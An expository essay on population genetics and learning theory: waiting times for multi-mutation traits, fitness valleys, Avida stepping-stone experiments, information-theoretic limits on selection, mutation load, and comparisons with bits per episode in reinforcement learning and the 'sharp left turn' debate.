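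*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2014) gives the same formulas with an extra factor of 2, because in its model a beneficial mutant survives with probability 2s instead of s. The table uses this version. With Weissman and colleagues' version, the waits in the first three rows would be twice as long.

| Route to the trait | Average wait | In the example |
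|---|---|---|
| One mutation | 1 / (N·U·2s) | 1,000 generations |
| Two mutations, the first neutral | 1 / (N·U·2√(U·s)) | 2.2 million |
| Two mutations, the first costing d = 1% | d / (N·U·2U·s) | 1 billion |
| Two mutations, the first giving a 1% benefit | Two one-mutation waits plus the time to spread | About 8,000 |

In the last row, a mutant with A takes about 5,000 generations to establish itself and another 1,400 to reach half the population. B then adds a further 4%, so it establishes itself after about 1,250 generations and reaches half the population after about 350 more. Changing the effect of A from a 1% cost to a 1% benefit thus shortens the wait from a billion generations to about 8,000. This is the value of a stepping stone, an intermediate state that is itself rewarded. (Neural-network training has a related measure, leap complexity, which counts how many new input variables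 a network must pick up at once without partial reward.)

The benefit has to be large enough to matter before B arrives. Weissman and colleagues show that an advantage below √(U·s), about 0.002% in the example, makes almost no difference to the wait for B. A disadvantage much below 2√(U·s), about 0.0045%, also makes little difference. Slightly harmful or slightly helpful mutations can therefore behave as neutral here.

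The neutral formula holds only for populations between about 1/√(U·s) and 1/U, or between 45,000 and 100 million in the example. In a smaller population, A usually spreads to everyone by drift before B arises. That takes 1/U generations, or 100 million, regardless of population size, because a larger population produces more mutants but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. In a larger population, many lines with A exist at once. With ten billion cells, which a few spoonfuls of dense bacterial culture can hold, the wait for both mutations falls to about 5,600 generations.

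The difference between neutral and harmful steps is even greater on longer routes. If the trait needs three mutations and the first two are neutral, the population of a million waits about 100 million generations. If each of the first two reduces fitness by 1%, the wait is about 10¹⁵ generations, because every additional harmful step multiplies it by d/U, which is a million here. Weissman and colleagues conclude that large populations can cross even wide plateaus surprisingly quickly, provided the intermediates are almost exactly neutral.

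In these calculations, the mutations occur in a fixed order. If either A or B can come first and both are neutral alone, the wait for the two-mutation trait is half as long.

### Harmful steps, easier alternatives and sex

A larger population does not always shorten the wait for a trait with a harmful intermediate. By Ochs and Desai's formulas, a population of 100 would cross the valley whose intermediate is 1% less fit in about 400 million generations, while a population of 2,000 would need about 500 billion. In the population of 100, drift is strong enough for the harmful mutation to take over occasionally, and B then has time to arise. In the population of 2,000, selection almost always stops the harmful mutation from taking over, and there are too few cells to produce many double mutants directly. A population of a million produces enough double mutants to bring the wait back down to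 a billion generations.

A real population may also have easier improvements available. Ochs and Desai modelled a choice between one immediately helpful mutation and a two-mutation route across a valley to a larger gain, and assumed that taking either route closed off the other. They checked their calculations against simulations, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the easy improvement, even though it closed off the larger gain. Smaller populations sometimes drifted across the valley. In very large ones, the double mutant could appear while the easy mutation was still spreading, and then overtake it.

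In the running example, suppose a rival mutation with a 1% fitness advantage arises at the same rate U. It takes about 5,000 generations on average to become established, so the trait with the harmful intermediate would become established first only about five times in a million. The Michigan bacteria faced a similar problem, but the route later reopened.

All these formulas describe asexual populations. Sex can combine A from one parent with B from another, but it can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that a low rate of recombination (the mixing of parental DNA) can shorten the wait by up to several orders of magnitude. Recombination starts to lengthen the wait when its rate between the two genes rises to about the selective advantage of the finished trait. They also found that if recombination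 is frequent and the single mutations are clearly harmful, the wait grows exponentially with population size, so a large population in effect never acquires the trait.

### When search time grows exponentially

The formulas so far cover routes of a few known steps. But a gene may be a thousand DNA letters long, and most sequences of that length do not perform any given function. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues asked how the time to find a function grows with the sequence length L in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014). If the time grows like L², doubling the length makes the search four times longer. If it grows exponentially, doubling the length roughly squares the time, and long sequences soon become impossible to find.

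In the basic model, the target is the large set of all sequences that differ from some ideal sequence in no more than a certain fraction of positions. Every sequence outside the target has the same fitness, so selection does not guide the population, which wanders at random, one mutation at a time.

*Detailed proofs for "The time scale of evolutionary innovation"* starts with sequences of L positions and an alphabet of two letters. If i positions are wrong, a random mutation corrects an error with probability i/L and creates a new one with probability (L − i)/L. The two are equally likely when half the positions are wrong. Closer to the target, there are fewer errors to correct, so most mutations lead away from it.

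Suppose a sequence has L = 1,000 positions and the target includes every sequence with at most 250 errors. Between 250 and 375 errors, a mutation is at least 5/3 times as likely to move the sequence away from the target as toward it. Crossing those 125 steps against this drift takes, on average, at least (5/3)¹²⁴ mutations, which is more than 10²⁷. With 2,000 positions and the same proportions, the average exceeds 10⁵⁵. If the target instead includes every sequence with up to half its positions wrong, the average number of mutations grows no faster than L².

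DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from the target at about three quarters of its positions, and the threshold is therefore three quarters instead of one half. For comparison, a bacterium that divided every 20 minutes for 3.5 billion years would go through fewer than 10¹⁴ generations.

These lower limits apply even when the search starts only a few mutations outside the target. A few searches reach it directly, but most drift away and take so long to return that they account for most of the average search time.

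Chatterjee and colleagues prove that running many searches in parallel, as life does across a vast number of cells, is not enough when the searches start far from the target. A thousand independent searches divide the wait by about a thousand at best, but doubling the sequence length L squares the wait, so the number of searches would also have to grow exponentially with L. Scattering many targets at random through the space of sequences need not help either, even if their number grows exponentially with L, because the space may grow faster. Chatterjee and colleagues also cite earlier results showing that recombination speeds up such searches by at most a factor proportional to L.

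One proposed solution is a regeneration process. Gene duplication, for example, can repeatedly produce a spare copy of an existing gene that is a small, fixed number of mutations, k, from the target. Most copies drift away and never reach it, but each new copy has another chance to mutate directly into it.

Suppose a copy of a gene is 1,000 letters long and two mutations from a target. Each letter can change to three others, so the first mutation is one of the two useful changes with probability 2/3,000, and the second is the remaining one with probability 1/3,000. About one copy in 4.5 million goes directly to the target without help from selection. For a gene twice as long, the figure is one in 18 million, which is only four times as rare. A single copy starting this close would almost certainly miss the target, but repeated starts from this distance make success likely in a feasible number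 of attempts.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the evolutionary biologist Claus Wilke objects that the result depends on the assumed landscape. He points out that on a perfectly smooth landscape with one peak, the search time grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length L. For example, if every round of an idealized search keeps the correct letters and redraws the wrong ones at random, a sequence of 1,000 DNA letters takes about 26 rounds to complete, and one of 2,000 takes only two or three more. Wilke also considers the regeneration process nearly a tautology, because it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds where the landscape allows it to.

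He is right that the theorem cannot show how long evolution takes in nature, because nobody knows how closely real landscapes resemble the model. His criticism is less fair to the theorem itself, because Chatterjee and colleagues also prove exponential times for some landscapes with slopes around the targets. A slope that covers only part of the space may therefore not be enough. The contrast between parallel searches and repeated nearby starts also shows that a great many attempts from a bad starting point can achieve less than a moderate number from a good one.

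### Stepping stones in digital organisms

Computer experiments can test the value of stepping stones because researchers can change which intermediate states earn a reward and keep everything else the same. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami published such a test in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, a software world in which short programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. Copying errors act as mutations. The ancestral program could copy itself but could not perform any logic operations.

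The researchers gave programs extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions, with more time for harder functions. Programs with more processing time copied themselves faster. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they agree. The programs had only one built-in logic operation, NAND, and EQU requires at least five uses of it in the right arrangement.

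EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of another 50 when only EQU was rewarded. The larger reward for EQU was available in both cases, so the rewards for simpler functions must have made the difference. No particular simpler function was essential, though, and the successful populations reached EQU by different routes.

The first programs that could perform EQU typically differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but the new function also depended on many mutations that had accumulated earlier. In one fully traced line of descent, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful when they occurred. One seriously harmful mutation came immediately before EQU. When the researchers reversed it in the first program with EQU, the program lost the function.

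That case showed that a harmful mutation could be part of a successful route, but not that harmful mutations helped evolution overall. Arthur Covert, Lenski, Wilke and Ofria tested this in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013) by comparing ordinary Avida populations with populations in which the software blocked harmful mutations. Over the long run, the ordinary populations reached higher fitness. Some harmful mutations combined with later ones to produce complex functions that were otherwise out of reach.

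The benefit shrank or disappeared when the researchers substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate. The valley-crossing formula explains why lowering the rate had this effect. A harmful line lasts only about 1/d generations, so it rarely acquires the second mutation in time when mutations are scarce. Mutations are far more frequent per position in Avida than in bacteria, which makes Avida's valleys much easier to cross. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that rewarded intermediates and harmful steps can matter in this way, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many generations a living population would need.

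### Does a long wait make new functions implausible?

Some critics of evolutionary theory argue from these waiting times that new functions could not have evolved in the time available. The biochemist Michael Behe, who defends intelligent design, made this argument about functions that need more than two specific mutations. Sanford, Brewer and colleagues (2015), in *The waiting time problem in a model hominin population*, applied it to human ancestors, who had small populations and long generations.

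Sanford and colleagues simulated populations of at least 10,000 individuals, with a generation time of 20 years and a mutation rate of about 1 in 100 million per DNA letter. Each population started with a short string of letters at one place in the genome and had to change every letter to match a specified target string. Partial matches brought no benefit. On average, a two-letter target took 84 million years (4.2 million generations) to arise and spread to every individual, and a five-letter target took 2 billion years (100 million generations). Higher mutation rates, larger benefits and larger populations shortened the wait, but the researchers still found it prohibitively long under the most generous settings they considered feasible.

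Theory also predicts long waits for one chosen string. Sanford and colleagues note that papers critical of Behe also found waits above 100 million years for two specific, mutually dependent mutations in a population of 10,000. But long waits for a string specified in advance are weak evidence about evolution in general, which can proceed through any helpful change, and many different changes may help.

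Weissman and colleagues calculate that the rates of alternative routes to a useful trait add up if the routes share no mutations. In the running example with a 1% fitness loss, a thousand separate pairs of mutations that each produced a useful trait would cut the wait for any one of them from a billion generations to a million. By the same addition, Sanford and colleagues' wait of 84 million years for one specified two-letter change would fall to about 84,000 years for any one of a thousand such changes.

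Alternatives that share their first mutation help less if that mutation is neutral. A hundred possible second mutations then shorten the wait by a factor of ten, the square root of a hundred. The line carrying the first mutation, A, doesn't need to grow as large before one of the second mutations occurs, but its chance of reaching the smaller size rises more slowly than the size falls. If the first mutation is clearly harmful, a hundred alternatives shorten the wait a hundredfold.

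Sanford and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that the wait would be shorter if the string could arise anywhere in the genome, an inexact match worked, some letters were already right, or each correct letter brought its own benefit. They defend their strict rules by treating the target as the last missing piece of a nearly complete gene. This answers the complaint that nobody expects a whole gene to appear from nothing, but it doesn't explain why this particular gene had to be completed or why no other change could have done the job.

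They also mention about 150 million DNA differences between humans and chimpanzees and infer that human evolution required many new strings. The total alone does not support that inference, because a difference can spread to a whole species by drift without providing any benefit. Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, which they discuss, attributes most such changes to drift.

The waiting-time argument still has force when only a few mutations can solve a fairly specific problem, such as surviving a particular drug, especially in a small population. The Michigan bacteria are a mixed case, because several kinds of mutation could give them citrate use, yet only one population evolved it.

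In nature, alternatives shorten the wait more when more combinations of mutations would be useful, but Weissman and colleagues stress that very little is known about how many would be. There are vastly more possible pairs of mutations than single mutations, so useful pairs could outnumber useful single mutations even if a much smaller fraction of pairs works. They cite work on influenza suggesting that changes to one of the virus's surface proteins often depend on such combinations. Wilke points to new genes that arose from DNA that previously coded for no protein, including an estimated 18 in the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line. Those genes are evidence against any general claim that new functions take too long to evolve, but they do not show how long any particular function should take.

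## How much can one round of selection add, in breeding and in training?

Most of the long waits calculated so far come from the rarity of useful variants, but another limit applies even when the variants already exist. Selection lets some individuals breed and not others, and a species can lose only so many offspring and still survive. Several researchers have expressed this limit in bits, where one bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities.

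Suppose two parents have 16 offspring and the population stays the same size, so on average two of the 16 survive to breed. Selection then keeps one in eight, which adds at most log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. It adds less if some deaths have nothing to do with genes. If accidents kill eight of the 16 at random, selection can only choose two of the remaining eight, which adds at most 2 bits.

The three bits measure how much more common a variant can become in one generation, here eightfold, rather than the information needed to identify the survivors. There are 120 ways to choose two individuals from 16, so identifying the pair takes log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Much of the disagreement over evolution's speed limit comes from measuring different quantities in bits.

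### The one-bit limit

In 1961 Motoo Kimura argued that a species able to double its population each generation can gain at most about one bit of information per generation, as Worden (2022) recounts in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*. For example, suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a useful variant, and selection removes half of all offspring each generation but never a carrier. The carriers' share doubles every generation and reaches 100% after ten. Each doubling counts as one bit, so the species gains ten bits in ten generations.

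Robert Worden argued in 1995 that if each pair has n offspring, a species gains less than about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run. He counts information in the phenotype, the observable body and behaviour. A species with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit if all its members become blue-eyed. It also gains one bit if its range of body weights narrows from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg. The limit applies to all traits combined. If brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation, 100 million generations of animal evolution would have put at most ten million bits of design into any brain.

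Worden says the limit also holds for sexual species, though he concedes that his mathematics was not rigorous. His measure rises when a trait becomes less variable, so it would not rise if a population's average weight moved from 50 to 90 kg and the spread stayed the same. A limit on this measure is therefore a poor guide to how fast breeders can push a trait beyond its old range.

### MacKay's faster rate

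The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √G bits with recombination.

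As in the breeder's equation, the response to selection depends on how much individuals differ. If a genome has 10,000 sites, each independently good with probability one half, individuals average 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if the top half survives, the survivors have about 40 extra good sites on average. Recombination then mixes their genomes and restores most of the variation. If every site mixes freely, each of the next several generations gains a little over 30 more.

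Forty extra good sites are not 40 bits, however. A puzzle Wei Dai posed in the comments on Yudkowsky's blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) helps explain why. A student who knows nothing takes a 100-question true/false exam, and a friend with the answer key can send only one bit. Guessing gives an expected score of 50. Sending the answer to one question raises it to 50.5. Revealing whether most answers are true or false, so that the student can mark every question that way, raises it to about 54. That one bit adds about four correct answers on average by making each of the 100 only slightly more likely to be right.

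MacKay's first generation works the same way. Each site's chance of being good rises from 50% to 50.4%, which by Shannon's formula gives a total of about 0.46 bits of information over 10,000 sites. The information grows with the square of the shift from 50%, so an equal shift adds more in later generations. After ten generations, each site has about a 53% chance of being good, and the total is about 30 bits. An asexual population with the same survival rate and no new mutations could gain at most ten bits in that time. Recombination therefore exceeds the limit of one bit per generation in this model, though by less than the count of good sites suggests.

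Worden replied in 2022 that the model does not describe any real organism. He objects that MacKay never defines information in the phenotype, and that only a privileged observer could tell which sites are good. He mainly objects to the assumption that fitness is additive, with each site contributing separately. A protein's ability to fold is not the sum of separate contributions from its DNA letters. A chain of chemical reactions needs every enzyme to work, and an eye or a brain needs many parts to fit together.

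This objection is strong for complex structures but weaker for reaction chains. If each improved enzyme multiplies fitness by a fixed factor, the individuals with the most improvements still rank highest, and MacKay's selection of the fitter half depends only on rank. The main difficulty arises when a part is useless or harmful until other parts are in place. Many traits don't have such parts, and the many small effects behind the maize breeders' gains in oil are fairly close to what MacKay assumed.

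Worden also considers a new trait that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. He divides it into ten stages of four bits, each with a 2% advantage. A stage that one individual in 16 has by chance takes about 130 generations to reach half the population, so ten stages take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. He sees no way for sex to speed up this spread. His total holds if each stage needs the one before it. But if every stage helps by itself, all ten can spread at the same time in a sexual population, and recombination brings them together. The whole process could then take little longer than one stage.

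### A bound that includes population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general bound in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define information as how much selection changes the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes, compared with mutation and random drift alone. They measure it at the population level (the frequencies of all genotypes), the genotype level (the genome of a randomly chosen individual) and the phenotype level (that individual's traits). Each of these figures is at least as large as the next.

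Their bound on the population-level gain in one generation is

gain ≤ k·N·C

where N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, a measure of how unequal individuals' chances of reproducing are:

C = Σ x·w·log₂ w

Here x is a genotype's share of the population, w is its fitness divided by the population average, and the sum runs over all genotypes. If only the fittest eighth can breed, C is 3 bits, the same as in the example of 16 offspring. The bound depends on population size because selection influences the choice of every parent. In an asexual population of 1,000, one parent is drawn for each of the 1,000 offspring, so the bound is 3,000 bits instead of 3.

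A population comes close to the bound only when selection on each gene is weak. A new mutation in one of 100 individuals has a 1% chance of taking over by drift alone. If selection lets only its carrier reproduce, the mutation is certain to take over. This adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6 bits, which is one bit per unit of cost. Very weak selection raises the chance only slightly above 1%, but it can add up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because much of it only makes the mutation spread faster, without changing the final outcome. Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden, who left chance out of their calculations, got much stricter limits.

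For a population of 10,000 with a modest cost of selection of 0.03 bits, the bound allows up to 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions can undo earlier gains.

| Source | Quantity | Result per generation | Main assumption |
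|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura (1961) | Increase in a favoured variant's share | About 1 bit if the population could double | Chance plays no part in the spread |
| Worden (1995) | Narrowing of observable traits | Less than about log₂(n/2) bits for n offspring per pair | Long-term average |
| MacKay (1999) | Number of good sites | Up to about 1 by mutation alone, of the order of √G with recombination | Every site contributes separately |
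| Hledík and colleagues | Change in the probabilities of population states | At most k·N·C bits | Close to the bound only under weak selection |

A few bits per generation is therefore not a general limit. A complex new structure may still arise at about that rate, but that would be because its parts depend on one another and suitable mutations take time to appear.

Interactions among genes can also make the amount of information hard to count. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a model in which changing any DNA letter alters the effect of changing every other. In this model, a genome of five million letters improves through only about 17 mutations before every further single change is harmful. Selection then protects all five million letters, so a common method would count ten million bits of information from selection, even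 though nearly the whole sequence is unchanged from the random one the population started with. Real genes interact less than this, but the example shows that a letter can matter to an organism even if it arose by chance rather than through selection.

Evolution also doesn't extract all the information that births and deaths contain. Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, simulated a population with two types, one twice as fit as the other, and compared it with a statistical procedure for identifying the fitter type. The procedure could be several times faster, though its estimates fluctuated more. It had the advantage of being able to reset the mix of types to the most informative one before every birth. A real population can't do this, and it moves away from the most informative mixes as the fitter type takes over.

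### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit to estimate how much meaningful DNA mammals can have. He assumed that selection in mammals is worth roughly one bit per generation, that the rate of copying errors is about one in 100 million per DNA letter, and that removing each harmful mutation requires one death or one failure to reproduce. Under these assumptions, selection could protect at most about 100 million of the human genome's three billion letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

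Yudkowsky's own simulation did not confirm the result, and he added a warning to the post. Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tested a range of mutation rates in a population of 1,000. Halving the mutation rate roughly quadrupled the amount of information the population could maintain, as long as the genome had room for more. Under Yudkowsky's formula, the amount would only have doubled.

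The mistake was to assume that one death removes only one mutation, when the least fit individuals tend to carry many harmful mutations, according to the LessWrong Wiki's summary of the discussion. In a genome with G relevant sites, removing the worse half of the population lowers the average number of mutations by roughly √G. If each site mutates with probability m, new mutations add about m·G per generation. Selection therefore removes mutations as fast as they arise when G is about 1/m². With m at one in 100 million, this allows about 10¹⁶ sites, far more than any genome contains.

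The corrected formula depends on random mating and perfect removal of the less fit half, so it is not an estimate for real mammals either. But it shows that the 25-megabyte figure does not follow from the argument. When a commenter changed the simulation to asexual reproduction, the amount of information was inversely proportional to the mutation rate, as Yudkowsky had expected. He withdrew his calculation but still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

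### Bits per episode in training

Training has a similar limit when the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded. In reinforcement learning, one complete attempt at a task is an episode. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If an episode succeeds with probability p, a success-or-failure reward gives an average of 1 bit of information per episode when p = 0.5, about 0.47 when p = 0.1, 0.08 when p = 0.01 and 0.011 when p = 0.001. The amount also falls as success becomes nearly certain, because an expected result conveys little information. At p = 0.001, a thousand episodes give about 11 bits on average, and about ten of those come from the one success expected among them. A model that has not yet had its first success has learned almost nothing from the reward.

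Supervised prediction provides feedback at every token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight, that token carries 3 bits. At an average of one bit per token, a worked solution of 10,000 tokens carries 10,000 bits, while a pass/fail reward for an attempt of the same length carries at most one bit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and treats the success of reinforcement learning under these conditions as a puzzle.

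In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord uses GPT-4 to check his estimate of how much a model can learn from text. He assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. This gives roughly 3 bits of storage per token, about as much as he thinks a token could teach. The match is suggestive, but storage per token doesn't measure how much the model learned from each token.

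*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, compared supervised and reinforcement learning in 60 small training runs. In each run, a learner had to memorize a random number between 1 and N. A supervised learner is shown the number, so the episodes it needs should not depend on N. A reinforcement learner gets only right-or-wrong feedback, so the episodes it needs should grow in proportion to N. The post reports that the runs agreed with the theory.

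The form of the feedback makes a large difference even in this toy task. With 1,024 possible numbers, a systematic guesser needs about 500 guesses on average if told only "right" or "wrong", but about ten if told "too high" or "too low". This is because "too high" or "too low" eliminates half of the remaining numbers, while "wrong" usually eliminates just one. One bit per episode therefore overstates what reinforcement learning gains when success is rare.

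*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, provides better evidence from actual language models. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or about 17 million, the smallest addition has only 8,192. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, a summary of the work, reports that even very small additions could match full training in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab says LoRA falls behind full training when the dataset is too large for the addition to store.

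Schulman argues that reinforcement learning supplies so little information per episode that a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA, can store it. In a model with eight billion parameters, the smallest LoRA has about three million. Even at one bit per parameter, it could store the results of about three million evenly balanced pass/fail episodes. The result fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a small change could also be enough if the model already had most of the ability and training only made it use that ability more often.

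The limit of one bit also depends on how trainers design the reward. If they score each step separately, an attempt with 100 steps can carry up to 100 bits. The update may use only part of the reward information. Sixteen attempts at a task that the model solves half the time carry up to 16 bits of reward, but a method that keeps only the best attempt uses at most log₂ 16, or 4 bits. When a model runs programs or searches for documents during an attempt, the results can add information beyond the reward. If the attempt succeeds and the update makes the model more likely to repeat it, some of that information can enter the parameters.

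Bits also don't measure how useful the learning is. Many of the bits in ordinary text concern the author's choice of words, which may have little to do with solving a problem. A pass/fail reward gives information directly about what the trainer wants. As in the exam puzzle, one well-chosen bit can improve many decisions slightly. Low information per episode is therefore a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to teach arbitrary facts slowly, but a weaker reason to expect it to change behaviour slowly.

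### Is evolution a fair guide to training speed?

Human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Some AI researchers expect a similar jump in AI systems, which they call a "sharp left turn". They argue that evolution produced brains that learn far faster than evolution itself, and that training might likewise produce something inside a model that learns far faster than the training process.

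Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal passes on its genes, but almost everything it has learned is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Human culture allowed some of this learning to survive. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 persisted, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI training has no similar loss to recover, because each update builds directly on the previous one.

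This is a strong argument against predicting a sudden jump from human history alone, since it gives a specific cause and a reason ordinary training lacks it. The figure of 100,000 is much less certain. It depends on assuming that a brain update and a generation of selection are equally informative, and nobody knows the true ratio. A model can also learn a method during a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends, unless someone saves the text or trains on it. Pope accepts that AI systems could speed up progress by contributing to AI research or seeking out useful training data, but he objects to using evolution as evidence for how abrupt that progress would be.

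Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a different contrast in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Everything natural selection passes on must fit through the genome, which in humans holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. A few genes must influence the growth of an entire brain. Gradient descent directly adjusts billions of parameters, which can store a vast number of separate patterns. They conclude that a thousand batches of training text can add much more information to a model than a thousand generations add to a genome, and that the two processes will often produce different solutions to the same problem.

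The information selection can add per generation is limited, but Yudkowsky and Soares are too confident in saying that it could learn only a handful of bits, given the bound Hledík and colleagues proved. The contrast with gradient descent is also strongest for supervised training. In reinforcement learning with a single pass/fail reward, an update may change billions of parameters, but the reward supplies at most one bit to guide those changes, so the number of parameters changed doesn't measure how much the model learned. Yudkowsky and Soares add that natural selection can sometimes find deeper solutions because it can change how an organism develops, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a fixed design.

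Selective breeding is in some ways closer to AI training than natural selection is. A breeder decides which behaviour to reward and in what surroundings, much as AI developers choose the reward and the training data. Breeders also start with animals that already differ, and a pretrained model already produces many different behaviours when sampled repeatedly. Breeding is therefore a useful guide to the early stages of reinforcement learning, when the main task is to make an existing behaviour more common.

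The comparison between breeding and training is weaker for the update itself. A breeder can accept or reject a whole animal but cannot tell which of its genes are responsible for a trait. Gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for every parameter, even when a single reward determines whether the whole attempt becomes more or less likely. The number of generations it took to produce a tame fox is therefore a poor guide to how many updates would produce a comparable change in a model.

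There are conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent do follow the same path on average. Suppose that mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction, that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives, and that the fitness landscape stays fixed. For every possible mutation, there is an equally likely one in the opposite direction, and on a slope one of the two is helpful. Its chance of spreading is proportional to its advantage, as in the 2s rule for a single mutation. Write δ for the mutation and g for the slope of fitness, so that the advantage is δ·g. The average change per mutation is then

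average of (δ·g)δ = σ²g

where σ² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The average therefore points straight up the slope, as a gradient step does.

This result justifies using the same landscape picture for both processes and helps explain why both can get stuck where every small change makes things worse. But living populations often don't meet its conditions. The duplication that gave the Michigan bacteria access to citrate was one large change rather than a tiny step, and clonal interference means many mutations compete at once. The fitness landscape also shifts when other species evolve, as it did for phage lambda when its host changed.

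Even where the conditions hold, the two processes move at very different speeds. In a space with a billion dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a small helpful random mutation improves fitness on average by only about 1/40,000 as much as a step of the same size along the gradient. This gap grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so there is no fixed rate for converting generations into SGD steps.

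## How do harmful and competing mutations limit the rate?

A higher mutation rate brings useful changes sooner, but it also damages existing functions, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. *E. coli* normally makes about one mutation per thousand genomes copied, according to *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli*. Strains with broken repair genes can make a hundred times as many. Whether they evolve a hundred times faster depends on how much damage they accumulate and how many of their useful mutations survive competition with each other.

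### Damage that selection cannot clear

Selection takes time to remove harmful mutations, and the mutation load is the loss of average fitness caused by those still present. Let U now stand for the number of new harmful mutations per genome per generation, and s for the amount by which each reduces fitness. A harmful mutation lasts about 1/s generations, so individuals carry about U/s of them on average. Multiplying U/s by s gives a load of about U, which doesn't depend on s because milder mutations last proportionally longer.

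More exactly, in very large populations where mutations act independently, average fitness is e^(−U) times that of an undamaged individual. *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* gives this as a classic result. The loss in fitness is 1% when U is 0.01, 10% when U is 0.1 and 63% when U is 1.

At a high enough mutation rate, selection can no longer preserve the best sequence at all. Manfred Eigen described this error threshold in 1971. In his model, one sequence of L sites leaves σ times as many copies as any other, and copying gets each site wrong with probability u. A whole copy is then free of errors with probability of about e^(−uL). The best sequence persists only if its advantage makes up for its spoiled copies, which means that σ·e^(−uL) must exceed 1, or

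L < ln(σ) / u.

With an advantage of σ = 10 and an error rate of u = 1 in 10,000, selection can maintain about L = 23,000 sites. Doubling the advantage to 20 raises this limit only to about 30,000, while halving the error rate raises it to about 46,000. Only sites where an error does harm count toward L.

For σ = 10, the limit is 2.3 errors per genome copied, more than 2,000 times the normal rate in *E. coli*. The error threshold therefore seriously constrains organisms that copy themselves very inaccurately, such as the earliest forms of life, but not ordinary bacteria.

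Finite populations can deteriorate well below that threshold. Hermann Muller pointed out in 1964 that an asexual population can lose its least-damaged individuals by chance. When mutation and selection are in balance, the number of individuals with no harmful mutations is about

N·e^(−U/s).

In a population of N = 100,000 where each harmful mutation reduces fitness by s = 0.02, a harmful mutation rate of U = 0.1 per genome per generation leaves about 670 individuals with no harmful mutations. Doubling U to 0.2 leaves about 5, and eventually none of them will have offspring free of harmful mutations. Individuals with one harmful mutation are then the fittest in the population, until chance eliminates them too. This process is called Muller's ratchet because an asexual line can recover only through a rare mutation that reverses the damage or compensates for it. Halving s reduces the number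 of mutation-free individuals exactly as much as doubling U does, so milder mutations accumulate more easily, though each one does less harm.

### What recombination changes

Recombination can rebuild an undamaged genome from two parents with damage in different places. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, calculates how much difference this could make. He imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by selectively breeding fruit flies, and an accomplice outside who catches one of her flies and reads its genome. The longest message she can send is the most information that selection can maintain in each genome against mutation. The bounds in the previous section instead limited how fast a population gains information.

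In Watkins's model, each site has two possible states, and the breeder keeps the half of the population that best matches an ideal genome. If the mutation rate per site, u, is 1 in 1,000 and nearly all the selected genomes have to be perfect, selection can maintain at most ln(2)/u sites, or about 690, with one bit each. This is Eigen's threshold with σ = 2. Without recombination, the amount of information that even the strictest selection can maintain grows only in proportion to log(N)/u, where N is the population size.

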